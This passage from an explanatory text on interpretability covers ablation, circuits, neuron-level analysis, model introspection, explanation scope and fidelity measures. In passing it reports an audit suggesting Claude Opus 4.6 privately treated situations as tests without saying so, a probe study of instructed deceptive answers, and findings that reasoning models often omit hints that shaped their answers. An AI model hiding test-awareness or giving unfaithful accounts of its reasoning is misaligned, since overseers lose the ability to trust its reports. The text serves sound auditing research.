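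In a newer variant, the code is text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions suggested that in some cases the model internally represented the situation as a test without mentioning this in its output. The researchers confirmed the findings by independent methods, which was necessary because the training rewards accurate rebuilding and does not explicitly reward faithful descriptions.

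### Ablation and patching

An expert can test whether a model uses a part by ablating it, which means switching it off, usually by setting its activation to zero or to its average over many inputs. The result depends on the input. For example, when both sensors read 1, ablating alarm A's neuron does not change the output, even though the alarm needs that neuron to detect a smoke-only fire.

In activation patching, the expert runs the model on a donor input, stores an activation, and substitutes it for the corresponding activation while the model processes a recipient input. This can distinguish alarms A and B, even though their outputs are identical. In alarm A, the neuron is 1 when only the smoke sensor is on, and inserting this 1 into a run with both sensors off raises the score from 0 to 1. In alarm B, the same donor input gives a neuron value of 0, so inserting it leaves the score at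 0.

Tiwari and colleagues used ablation to distinguish information that is present in a language model from information the model uses. They instructed Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to respond deceptively to factual statements with "True" or "False", and took an existing probe that predicts truth from the model's activations. They then ranked the 16,384 features of a sparse autoencoder once by how closely each feature aligned with the probe, and again by how strongly the model's choice between "True" and "False" responded to it. The two top-100 lists shared only 12 features.

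Ablating 16 of the features that ranked high on both lists changed 13% of the answers, and ablating 54 of them changed 27%. Ablating features that ranked high only for the probe changed 6%, and ablating random features changed 1%. The difference was smaller on statements not used in the ranking, where ablating the shared features changed 12.2% of the answers and ablating the probe-only features changed 8.5%. The probe therefore used some relevant features, but its weights were a poor guide to which features mattered. The experiment covers only one probe in one model.

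Patches also differ in strength. In *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) patched features to switch a model's preference between "is" and "are". Even a fixed dictionary allows more than one code for the same activation, so they compared patches from two ways of computing the code. The patch from the standard encoder switched the verb in 175 of 304 cases. An alternative patch, scaled to the same total size, failed to switch 11 of these but switched one case that the standard patch had not. When they instead scaled the alternative patch to have the same overall effect on the output, its decisions matched the standard patch's in every case. A report that a feature "controls" an answer therefore means little unless it gives the strength of the intervention.

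### Circuits and attribution graphs

A circuit is a small set of components that is said to produce a particular behaviour. Anyone can name a set, so researchers check it by ablation. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, use two measures. Let m be a measure of the behaviour, such as the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is" after "The parents":

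faithfulness = (m with only the circuit − m with everything ablated) / (m of the whole model − m with everything ablated)

completeness = (m without the circuit − m with everything ablated) / (m of the whole model − m with everything ablated)

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. This completeness is unrelated to the completeness property of integrated gradients.

A circuit that explains a model's output for one input may be useless for another. One example is the circuit made up of alarm A's hidden neuron, with ablation setting values to zero. When only the smoke sensor is on, the neuron alone gives the full score and the alarm without it gives 0, so the circuit is perfect. When both sensors are on, the neuron is 0 and the whole score comes from the heat reading, so faithfulness is 0 and completeness is 1.

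Testing every component separately takes a long time, so some methods estimate each component's effect from gradients. EAP-IG applies integrated gradients inside the model, along a straight line between an altered input and the original. RelP uses layer-wise relevance propagation instead.

An attribution graph shows the circuit for a single prompt as a network of features joined by weighted arrows. Researchers first identify the features and then trace how they interact (Anthropic, 2025). To calculate the arrows, they use a replacement model in which simple linear steps imitate the original model near that prompt. If someone asks for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the graph might show a feature for Dallas activating one for Texas, which in turn raises the logit of "Austin". The answer alone would not show whether the model used Texas as an intermediate step.

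These graphs explain much more deeply than a heat map does, but their coverage is narrow. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, a summary of Anthropic's work, reports that understanding the circuits takes a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of only tens of words, and cautions that some of what researchers see may come from the tools rather than the model.

### How well circuits describe a task

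A circuit that passes an ablation test may still explain little. If removing it damages every other task just as much, it could be general machinery, like a computer's power supply. Li and Subramani (2026) tested for this in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* using two further properties. A circuit is consistent if the same components recur across examples of a task, and specific if removing it damages that task more than others.

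The researchers studied six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, working out which of two named people a sentence refers to, copying colours from the text, and two sets of science questions. The five models came from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families and had two to four billion parameters. For each task, the researchers found a circuit for each of 1,000 examples by taking the 10% of components with the highest attribution scores. The task's circuit consisted of every component that appeared in at least half of these circuits. They ablated the task's circuit and measured accuracy on 200 other examples.

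They did all this at two levels of detail. At the coarse level, the components were attention heads and whole MLP blocks, of which a model has between 234 and 1,188. At the fine level, they were single MLP neurons, of which it has between 229,376 and 350,208. Two formulas summarise the results:

reuse = average share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit

specificity gap = loss of accuracy from ablating the task's own circuit − average loss from ablating the other five tasks' circuits

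| | Heads and MLP blocks | Single neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median reuse, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Median reuse, RelP | 78.4% | 4.5% |
| Specificity gap, EAP-IG | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
| Specificity gap, RelP | 5.4 points | 26.8 points |
| Overlap between EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task | 0.23 | 0.16 |

Circuits of attention heads and MLP blocks recur across examples but are hardly specific to their tasks, while circuits of neurons are task-specific but have few neurons that recur. For five of the six tasks, ablating the head and MLP circuits clearly did more damage than ablating the same number and type of randomly chosen components. The exception was Boolean logic, where reuse was high but the effect of ablation was small.

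The coarse circuits lack specificity because they share so many components. In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 components belonged to the EAP-IG circuits of all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLP blocks. Li and Subramani also ablated only the components that one task's circuit had and another's lacked. This generally damaged other tasks at least as much as the task whose circuit had the components. The exception was addition, which lost 95% of its accuracy while the other tasks lost 25% on average, so a coarse circuit does sometimes contain a task's own mechanism.

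The last row of the table is the most troubling for auditors, because two of them could examine the same model with different methods and name largely different parts as responsible for the same behaviour. The overlap is the number of components that two circuits share divided by the number that belong to at least one of them. If each circuit had 100 components, an overlap of 0.23 would mean that they shared about 37. EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56, which would be about 72 shared components, so changing the method altered the circuit more than changing the task did.

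Li and Subramani interpret the shared components more favourably. A model may build general tools and reuse them for many tasks, which could help it cope with new ones. In that case, the shared core is worth studying for its own sake. But anyone who claims to have found the circuit for a task still has to show that removing the circuits for other tasks doesn't harm performance on that task just as much.

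### Neurons or sparse features

The results also depend on which units make up a circuit, and researchers disagree about which to use. In 2023 the case against using individual neurons seemed strong because many respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs, such as the faces of cats and the fronts of cars (Anthropic, 2023). The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over several of them. If so, an expert must first separate the concepts, which sparse autoencoders are meant to do.

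Arora and colleagues reopened the question by measuring how many units a circuit needs. Using RelP on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, they found circuits of about 200 neurons with almost perfect faithfulness and completeness, as compact as circuits of sparse features. Earlier comparisons had used the outputs of the MLP blocks instead of the activations of the neurons inside them, which made the circuits about a hundred times larger. In a related model, they also found small groups of neurons that map a city to its state, and altering these neurons changed the model's answer. Working with neurons helps an auditor because it requires no auxiliary network and leaves no unexplained remainder.

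*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) treats the positive and negative activations of a neuron separately and estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of these halves have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs. In 2023, an automated project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI counted only about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable. Much of the apparent confusion comes from neurons expanding what they respond to during training. One neuron first responded to "iy", then to "diy", and finally to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says the 90% figure depends on what counts as one job and how weak an activation can be and still be considered.

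*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up on another model, tested whether short descriptions of neurons allow predictions. Given a neuron's description, a second model could distinguish passages the neuron responds to from random text with 95% accuracy. This is better evidence than a plausible label, though random text is an easy comparison. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons really have several unrelated roles.

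Looking at what a neuron adds to the model, instead of what activates it, resolves part of the dispute. A neuron in an MLP block always adds the same list of numbers to the residual stream, multiplied by its activation. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, November 2026) describes a neuron that responds to questions about a password-cracking tool and about the author of the fourth Gospel. The topics are unrelated, but the neuron adds "John" in both cases, for John the Ripper and for the evangelist. In the paper's samples, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer. However, making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons.

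An expert can understand each neuron in a model and still be unable to follow how the model handles one word, because too many neurons may be involved. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a pseudonymous reply, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 models needs per token to keep its prediction error from rising by more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. These counts do not refute Cammarata's estimate, which concerns the meaning of single neurons.

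Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons. If so, sparse features could still be useful for explaining the residual stream, even if neurons are the better unit inside MLP blocks.

Li and Subramani's results suggest that the choice between sparse features and neurons matters less than the dispute over them implies. In Gemma-2-2B, circuits of sparse features were about as task-specific as circuits of neurons and only slightly more consistent across examples. Neither unit gave a circuit that was both task-specific and consistent. The case for neurons has become much stronger in the past year, and starting with them is reasonable when a model's weights are accessible, because they are already part of the model. But choosing either unit helps an expert little unless an intervention confirms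 what the chosen units do.

### A language model's own account

A language model can also explain its own decisions by writing out its reasoning or answering questions about its internal state. These explanations often mention intermediate steps, so they appear to have great depth, but the model may not have carried out those steps.

Researchers can test whether a model's written reasoning reveals what influenced its answer by adding an influence themselves. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave models questions with and without a hint to the answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had influenced it, and a faithful explanation should have mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Both models date from early 2025, so the percentages may not apply to current ones, but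 the test is easy to repeat on any model.

Reports about internal states are harder to check, because nobody knows in advance what a correct report would contain. Researchers therefore insert a known state. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) added the activity pattern of a concept to a model's activations and asked the model about it. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 could sometimes name the concept, but Lindsey calls the ability "highly unreliable and context-dependent".

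When a model correctly answers "yes" to the question of whether something was inserted, the explanation can be simple. The insertion may disturb the model in a general way that makes "yes" more likely. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) cites evidence that models can detect a disturbance without reliably identifying its content. The model may also guess correctly. In one prompt from *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), the model is told that the researcher will insert a thought on half of the trials, so a model that guesses will be right about half of the time. The model is also asked to name the concept, which is much harder to guess.

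In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) kept the text fixed so that the input could not provide clues. They inserted a concept at one of ten positions or nowhere, and found two small groups of attention heads that contribute to the model's report. Router heads supply the position, and gate heads affect whether the model reports it. Interfering with the gate heads could suppress the report even when the router heads supplied the position. So at least some reports depend on the inserted state, and a missing report does not show that the state is absent.

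In *Latent Introspection*, Kulveit (2026) found the same gap between activity and report in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model answered that nothing had been inserted, but the logit lens, which converts the activity of intermediate layers into next-token scores, showed clear signs of detection that weakened in the final layers. When the prompt included accurate information about how introspection in AI works, the detection rate rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6%. An auditor could therefore get opposite answers from the same model by wording the prompt differently.

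The newest results are less encouraging. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), researchers inserted a pain state into a model. The state changed the model's behaviour, and they could still detect it where the answer formed. They could train the model to name the state without error, but when they only asked about it, the reports exceeded those in matched controls in just one case, by 2.2 percentage points. In *LLM Introspection*, Shiller (2026) repeated earlier experiments on many models and concluded in December that other factors can account for much of the apparent introspection. Shiller adds that outsiders cannot directly test the most promising models, so it is up to the companies to show that their models are different.

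Even a reliable report from a model would cover only part of its computation. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) describes a small set of internal representations that models can report and use flexibly in reasoning, alongside much more automatic processing. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), describes representations outside this set as less reportable. An auditor who relied on a model's reports could therefore miss most of the processing, even if the reports were honest.

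Experts should not treat a language model's account of its own reasoning as a deeper explanation than any other output until an intervention confirms it. The account can still be a good source of hypotheses. If a model writes that it found the capital by first identifying the state as Texas, an expert can look for the activity that represents Texas and replace it with the activity that represents California. If the answer changes from Austin to Sacramento, that is good evidence that the account was right about this step on this prompt.

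## Scope of explanations

The scope of an explanation is the set of inputs and outputs for which it should hold. A local explanation covers one input, a regional explanation covers a group of inputs, and a global explanation covers every input the model accepts. *fmeffects* (2023), a paper on a software package for explaining models, uses the same three levels. An intervention that works on one prompt supports a claim about that prompt, but experts usually want to know more than that. Scope can also be limited to part of an output, so an explanation of why a translation program chose one word need not hold for the rest of the sentence.

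Poretschkin and colleagues use "breadth" for whether every output needs an explanation. Scope also depends on how many cases each explanation covers, which breadth does not specify. A bank that explains all of its loan decisions has full breadth, even if each explanation applies to a single customer.

### From one input to the next

The fire alarm whose score is the larger of its two readings shows how little a local result may say about other inputs. With a baseline of 0, the Shapley values in the four on-off cases are:

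| Smoke, heat | Score | Shapley value of smoke | Shapley value of heat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

An expert who has only seen the last case might expect a smoke reading of 1 to contribute 0.5 in general, but it contributes 1 when only the smoke sensor is on. Each sensor's average contribution over the four cases is 0.375, which correctly indicates that the sensors matter equally overall but is wrong for every individual case.

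Conversely, a local explanation can reflect how the model behaves on other inputs. Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, prove that a feature can have a non-zero Shapley value even if the model ignores it in the region where the input lies. For example, a switch might make an alarm use only the smoke sensor by day and only the heat sensor by night. Consider a daytime case in which both sensors read 1. If the software fills in missing features from records in which day and night are equally common, each sensor is on half the time, and all three features are independent, the Shapley values are 0.375 for smoke, 0.125 for heat and 0 for the switch. Shapley values average each feature's effect over every order in which the features can be added, and heat gets credit because the calculation still includes night-time cases when heat is added before the switch. The 0.125 correctly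 describes heat's contribution to the difference between this case's output and the average output, but it is misleading for someone who wants to know which sensor the alarm is using now.

### Rules that state where they apply

LIME fits its surrogate in a neighbourhood that the reader never sees. If an explanation of "This movie is not bad" gives the word "not" a positive weight, a reader may wrongly expect it to be positive in "not good" as well. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, call this problem unclear coverage. Their method returns an if-then rule instead of a list of weights, such as "if the text contains 'not' and 'bad', the prediction is positive". Two numbers describe a rule:

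precision = share of inputs satisfying the rule that get the same output as the explained input

coverage = share of all inputs that satisfy the rule

The program starts with an empty rule, adds conditions one at a time, and tests the candidate rules on altered copies of the input. It returns the rule with the largest coverage among the candidates that very probably reach a required precision, which is 95% in the paper.

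Suppose an inspector wants to know why the alarm is silent when both sensors are off. A log contains 1,000 readings: 864 with both sensors off, 96 with only smoke, 36 with only heat, and 4 with both.

| Rule for "silent" | Readings it applies to | Coverage | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke is off | 900 | 90% | 864 / 900 = 96% |
| Heat is off | 960 | 96% | 864 / 960 = 90% |
| Both are off | 864 | 86.4% | 864 / 864 = 100% |

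With a required precision of 95%, the best rule is "if smoke is off, the alarm is silent". The 4% of cases it gets wrong are all 36 readings with heat but no smoke, so it misses every fire of that type. An auditor should ask to see the exceptions as well as the precision. The precision also depends on which readings are in the log. In a foundry, where high heat readings are common, the same rule for the same alarm would be much less precise.

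Ribeiro and colleagues tested the method on data about incomes, re-arrests and loans, with three models for each. The rules had an average precision of 93% to 100% on new cases, compared with 66% to 81% for LIME explanations applied to every new case, regardless of how far it was from the case being explained. But a rule covered only 1% to 29% of cases on average.

In one study, 26 people who had taken or were taking a machine learning course saw explanations and then predicted what the model would do, or answered "I don't know". After seeing one rule about the income model, they made predictions for 43% of new cases and were always right. After one LIME explanation, they made predictions for 89% and were right 68% of the time. After a second explanation, accuracy on the income data was similar (87% with rules and 90% with LIME). On the re-arrest data, participants were right 98% of the time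 after one explanation of either kind, but after two they were right 96% of the time with rules and 73% with LIME. The clearest benefit of rules was that people knew better when not to make a prediction.

A rule can become so specific that it is hardly useful. The income model placed one man just above the $50,000 line, and the rule for his case needed nine conditions, including his age group, occupation and race. A reader could learn little from it except that the case was close.

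### What averages hide

Experts who want a global explanation often start with a partial dependence plot, which shows how the average prediction changes as one feature varies. For each value x of the feature, the software inserts x into all N records and averages the model's scores:

partial dependence at x = (1/N) × Σ f(x, other features of record i)

The average is misleading when a feature has opposite effects in different groups. Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, give an example with three features, a, b and c, that range from −1 to 1:

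outcome = 0.2a − 5b, plus 10b if c is at least 0

The part of the outcome that depends on b is 5b in one half of the records and −5b in the other:

| | b = −1 | b = 0 | b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records with c at least 0 | −5 | 0 | 5 |
| Records with c below 0 | 5 | 0 | −5 |
| Average | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Goldstein and colleagues generated 1,000 records from this formula, with some noise, and trained a model on them. The partial dependence plot for b was almost flat, as if b did not matter. When they drew one curve per record instead of the average, the curves split into a rising group and a falling group. A model of Boston house prices showed a milder version of this pattern. The average curve for the age of the homes was largely flat, but predicted prices tended to rise with age in districts with larger homes and fall in districts with smaller ones.

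A regional explanation is a compromise between a single average curve and a thousand individual curves, which are hard to read. *Effector* (2024) describes another software package, which scores how much an average curve hides and uses the score to decide whether to divide the inputs into regions, each with its own curve. In the example above, a split at c = 0 gives two straight lines and loses no information. *GRANITE* (2026) defines the regions as a partition, so every input belongs to exactly one, and restricts the comparison data to the region. A regional explanation describes the fire alarm perfectly, because the score is the smoke reading where smoke reads at least as high as heat, and the heat reading elsewhere.

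Amoukou and Brunel instead form regions by training one model with all features and others that each leave out one feature, then grouping the records by how much worse each prediction gets. Because this method compares several trained models, it measures how much the task depends on a feature, which may differ from how much a particular finished model depends on it.

Another common way to get a global result is to average the absolute SHAP values of a feature over many records. This prevents positive and negative values from cancelling out, but the model may still use a feature whose average is zero. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) describes a model with two features whose data all lie on a ring. The model's output clearly depends on the first feature, yet that feature's SHAP value is zero everywhere on the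 ring. SHAP combines feature values from different records, which creates inputs off the ring, and the model's outputs there can hide the dependence.

An expert can widen the scope of a SHAP analysis by shuffling each column of the data separately and computing the SHAP values on the shuffled records. A small average for a feature then does imply that the feature has little effect. Anyone who uses SHAP to show that a model ignores a forbidden feature should include this extra step.

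*The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) proves a mathematical counterpart to Rudin's argument that an explanation cannot match a model everywhere. It shows that any explanation simpler than the model must be wrong for some input, with simplicity measured by the length of the shortest program that computes a function. The proof doesn't establish how many inputs an explanation must get wrong or whether those inputs matter. An explanation with a smaller scope can still be simple and exact, like the half of the alarm's explanation that applies when the smoke reading is higher.

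### Auditing without access to the model

A narrow scope makes an explanation easier to get right but can make it harder to check. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, consider a company that publishes its decisions with explanations but keeps the model secret. The company might make the explanations up, and an auditor or a group of customers wants to find out. The argument rests on four premises:

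1. The auditor receives a random sample of inputs with the decision and the explanation for each, and cannot choose further inputs.
2. Each explanation consists of a region around its input and a simple rule that should match the model's decisions there.
3. To estimate how often the rule is wrong, the auditor needs several sampled inputs that lie in the region.
4. The regions are small. In the smallest, a random input lands with probability λ.

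The auditor wants to estimate the share of inputs with a bad explanation, one whose rule is wrong for more than a chosen fraction of its region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that the sample needed grows almost in proportion to 1/λ. For any auditing procedure, there are a model and a set of explanations for which a smaller sample gives a wrong estimate at least a third of the time. They also describe a procedure that needs only a sample roughly proportional to 1/λ, so region size is the main obstacle.

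The size of the regions depends on the data. In one example from the paper, the inputs lie on three nested spheres, and the model separates the middle sphere from the other two. If a linear rule explains the decision for a point on the outer sphere and applies within a ball around that point, then either the rule is wrong for at least a sixth of the inputs in the ball, or the ball contains at most 3^(1−d) of all inputs, where d is the number of features. For 20 features, that is less than one input in a billion. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg expect heat maps for images to be similarly local, though they argue this from examples and did not measure it. Anchors rules are much easier to audit on tables with few features, where many cover several per cent of the cases.

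The first premise fails for an expert with full access to the model, because the expert can choose the inputs. If a region contains one input in a million, a random sample of a million will include only one from that region on average. The expert can instead generate 300 inputs inside the region and run the model on each. If the rule is right for all 300, the expert can be 95% confident that it is wrong for less than 1% of inputs generated this way. The expert needs only permission to submit inputs, not the model's weights. The generated inputs must resemble real ones, which is easier to achieve for loan applications than for images.

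The theorem concerns the worst case, so many models will be easier to audit. It does not cover Shapley values, which Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg exclude because it is unclear what region or rule they correspond to. This is a weakness of Shapley values as much as of the theorem. A published Shapley value implies nothing definite about the next applicant, so even an auditor who may submit any input has no such implication to test.

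### Models with too many possible inputs

General-purpose language models accept so many inputs that no one can test more than a tiny fraction. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^50 possible ten-token prompts. An expert can still make an exhaustive claim by fixing most of the input. *Rule-Based Explanations for Retrieval-Augmented LLM Systems* (Rorseth, Godfrey and colleagues, 2025) does this for systems that retrieve documents and add them to the prompt, keeping the question and the instructions fixed and varying only which documents the model receives.

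In one example, a system with three medical documents recommends an ineffective treatment for Long COVID. To confirm the rule "whenever document 2 is included, the recommendation is ineffective", the program checks all four combinations that contain document 2. If it finds an exception, it discards the rule and every broader rule that includes the same exception. A valid rule therefore has no exceptions within its scope, but it covers only one question and three documents. The number of combinations doubles with each added document and exceeds a million at 20 documents.

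An expert who cannot test every input can sample from a named set and report how often the explanation matches the model. *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (2025) extracts rules that imitate language models used as judges. For one judge, the rules agreed with the model on 98% of one dataset and 71% of another. The names of the datasets are therefore more useful to an auditor than the word "global" in the title.

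Claims about a model's internal parts need the same care, since a circuit that explains one input may not explain the next. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use refusals as an example in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. If changing a layer's activations changes how often the model refuses requests, this shows that the intervention works under the tested conditions, but not that the layer contains the model's only refusal mechanism or that the intervention will work on new kinds of attack.

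*Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) warns that explanations can create an illusion of understanding if researchers check them only on the kind of data used to produce them. It calls for explanations that predict when the model will fail. Poretschkin and colleagues likewise note that testing an explanation method may require data from outside the application's domain.

There is some evidence that studying a model on familiar data can help predict its behavior on unfamiliar data. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) trained 270 small models to classify strings of parentheses. Attention patterns on familiar strings helped predict which rule a model would follow on unfamiliar ones, even when the model did not use those patterns in a straightforward way. Because the models were tiny and the task artificial, the result justifies little more than trying the same with larger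 models.

A scope claim is only useful if a test could prove it wrong. "These neurons cause refusals" is hard to disprove because a defender can dismiss any exception as an unusual prompt. A better version is "In version 3 of the model, setting these 40 neurons to zero lowers the refusal rate on English requests from the 2026 test log by at least 20 percentage points." This version specifies the model, the intervention, the inputs, the output and the size of the effect. The expert should write it down before drawing a new sample from the log, so that a drop of only 5 points in a large sample would refute it. The expert can also predict and test where the effect ends, for example that it will be absent for requests in German.

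## Fidelity of explanations to the model

A claim about a model can have a precise scope and still be false. Fidelity is the match between an explanation and the model, and much of the literature calls it "faithfulness". Researchers measure it in many ways, and measures called "fidelity" can test quite different things. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying VXAI*, reviewed 362 publications that introduce or use automatic measures of explanation quality, including fidelity, and sorted the measures into 41 groups.

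### Outputs, responses and internal computation

In the Fraunhofer catalog, fidelity means that the prediction an explanation suggests is close to the model's actual output. Stefanowski (2026), in *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data*, likewise describes it as the extent to which a surrogate's predictions agree with the original model's. For the fire alarm whose score is the larger of its smoke and heat readings, LIME's equal-weight surrogate predicts 1.25 instead of 1 when both sensors read 1. The Shapley values of 0.5 and 0.5 add up to exactly 1, but so would attributions of 5 for smoke and −4 for heat. Any method that forces its attributions to add up to the score passes this test for the explained input, however wrong the individual attributions are.

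An explanation can also match how the output responds when the input changes. The alarm's Shapley values don't match this response if one reads each value as the effect of removing one sensor.

It is harder to show that an explanation matches the model's internal computation. The statement "the hidden neuron detects smoke-only fires" is true of alarm A and false of alarm B, although the two alarms have identical outputs. Testing such a statement requires intervening inside the model. *DifFRACT* (2026), a paper on tracing circuits in image generators, explains that this is necessary because an attribution graph can be internally consistent and still mispredict what happens in the original model. The researchers therefore ablated each graph's 30 most influential features one by one in the original model and compared the effects with the graph's predictions. The 86 graphs they tested came from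 their case studies and are not a random sample.

Dembinsky and colleagues point out that an explanation can be plausible to a human and still be wrong about the model. For example, a heat map that highlights the bird in a photograph looks right, but it is inaccurate if the model relies on the background. In a survey that Stefanowski describes, 148 people chose the best heat maps for photographs of animals. Their choices correlated with the body parts and markings they expected to matter, such as the stripes of tigers and zebras. A survey like this measures how convincing the maps are, and it would give the same result if the network had ignored the stripes.

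### Three measures on the alarm

Most automatic measures test how the output responds to changes. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, compare several, including infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Infidelity applies to attributions:

infidelity = average of [φ · I − (f(x) − f(x − I))]²

Here I lists the amounts by which the features of x are lowered, φ · I is the drop in the score that the attributions φ predict, and the expression in round brackets is the actual drop. Lower is better. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness apply to a selection of features, such as a few words in a text or the features with the highest attributions:

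sufficiency = f(x) − f(x with only the selected features)

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without the selected features)

An explanation is better when its sufficiency value is low, meaning the selected features are enough to keep the score up, and its comprehensiveness value is high, meaning the score depends on those features.

For the alarm with both sensors at 1 and a baseline of 0, there are three possible removals. If they are equally likely, the infidelity of two explanations is:

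| Sensors removed | Actual drop | Drop predicted by 0.5 and 0.5 | Drop predicted by 1/3 and 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke | 0 | 0.5 | 0.333 |
| Heat | 0 | 0.5 | 0.333 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 0.667 |
| Infidelity | | 0.167 | 0.111 |

The Shapley values have higher infidelity than attributions of 1/3 each, which have the lowest infidelity possible here even though they do not add up to the score. This result depends on which removals are included in the average. If only one sensor at a time can fail, attributions of 0 and 0 have zero infidelity and the Shapley values have an infidelity of 0.25. If both sensors always fail together, every pair of attributions that adds up to 1 has zero infidelity. An infidelity figure therefore means little unless the expert also knows which changes went into the average.

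The explanation "smoke" selects only the smoke sensor. Its sufficiency is 0, the best possible value, because smoke alone keeps the score at 1. Its comprehensiveness is also 0, the worst possible value for this alarm, because heat alone keeps the score at 1 too. Both results are correct, since smoke is enough to set off the alarm but not necessary.

The same calculations separate the three alarms that had identical Shapley values:

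| | Maximum | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity of 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.167 | 0 | 0.167 |
| Sufficiency of "smoke" (lower is better) | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Comprehensiveness of "smoke" (higher is better) | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

Infidelity shows that the Shapley values describe the averaging alarm perfectly and the other two imperfectly, but it does not distinguish the maximum from the minimum. Comprehensiveness distinguishes them, and it measures what happens when one sensor fails, which is what the inspector asked. An explanation that names every feature always has a sufficiency of 0, so comparisons are fair only between explanations that name the same number of features.

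### Why the measures disagree

Shanklin and colleagues prove that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank the same explanations in opposite order. Their example is a model with four features that gives the explained input a score of 20. Infidelity here averages over removals of a single feature, which lower the score by 12, 3, 2 or 1, depending on the feature. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness use the two features with the highest attributions. Keeping only features 1 and 2 gives a score of 1, compared with 7 for features 2 and 3, 6 for features 3 and 4, and 5 for features 1 and 4.

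| Attributions | Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each of the three explanations scores best on one measure. The attributions 12, 3, 2 and 1 exactly predict the effect of removing each feature on its own, but their top two features rank last on the other two measures. A developer who is allowed to choose the measure after seeing the results can therefore make any of the explanations look best.

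To find out where such disagreements come from, Shanklin and colleagues rewrote eight measures in one form:

fidelity = combination, over altered inputs x′, of a judgment based on f(x) and f(x′)

Each measure needs a choice of altered inputs, a rule for judging the model's response to each, and a way to combine the judgments. Faithfulness correlation combines them by calculating a correlation, and the other seven average them.

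| Measure | Altered inputs | Favourable response |
|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Features change by chosen or random amounts | The score changes as the attributions predict |
| Faithfulness correlation | Random sets of features take baseline values | Larger drops go with larger sums of attributions |
| Comprehensiveness | Selected features disappear | The score drops |
| Area over the perturbation curve | Top-ranked image regions turn into random pixels, step by step | The score drops early |
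| Prediction gap, important features | Noise disturbs the top-ranked features | The score changes a lot |
| Sufficiency | Only selected features remain | The score stays high |
| Insertion | Top-ranked pixels return to a blurred image, step by step | The score recovers early |
| Prediction gap, unimportant features | Noise disturbs all other features | The score hardly changes |

Shanklin and colleagues argue that each of the eight measures defines a different quantity, so better measurement would not make them agree. They attribute the disagreement to the explanations, whose form leaves their meaning open. The selection "smoke" can mean that the score depends on smoke or that smoke is enough to produce it. A list of attributions can be read as a prediction of changes, a ranking, or a way to select the top few features. Fidelity requires an explanation to be accurate, but no one can test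 this until someone decides what the explanation means, and only its purpose can settle the meaning.

The argument covers feature attributions and feature selections in models that the expert tests through their inputs and outputs. It does not cover claims about internal computation, although they have the same problem. For example, "these neurons cause refusals" can mean either that the model refuses less without them or that activating them is enough to make it refuse.

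### Credit denials in the United States

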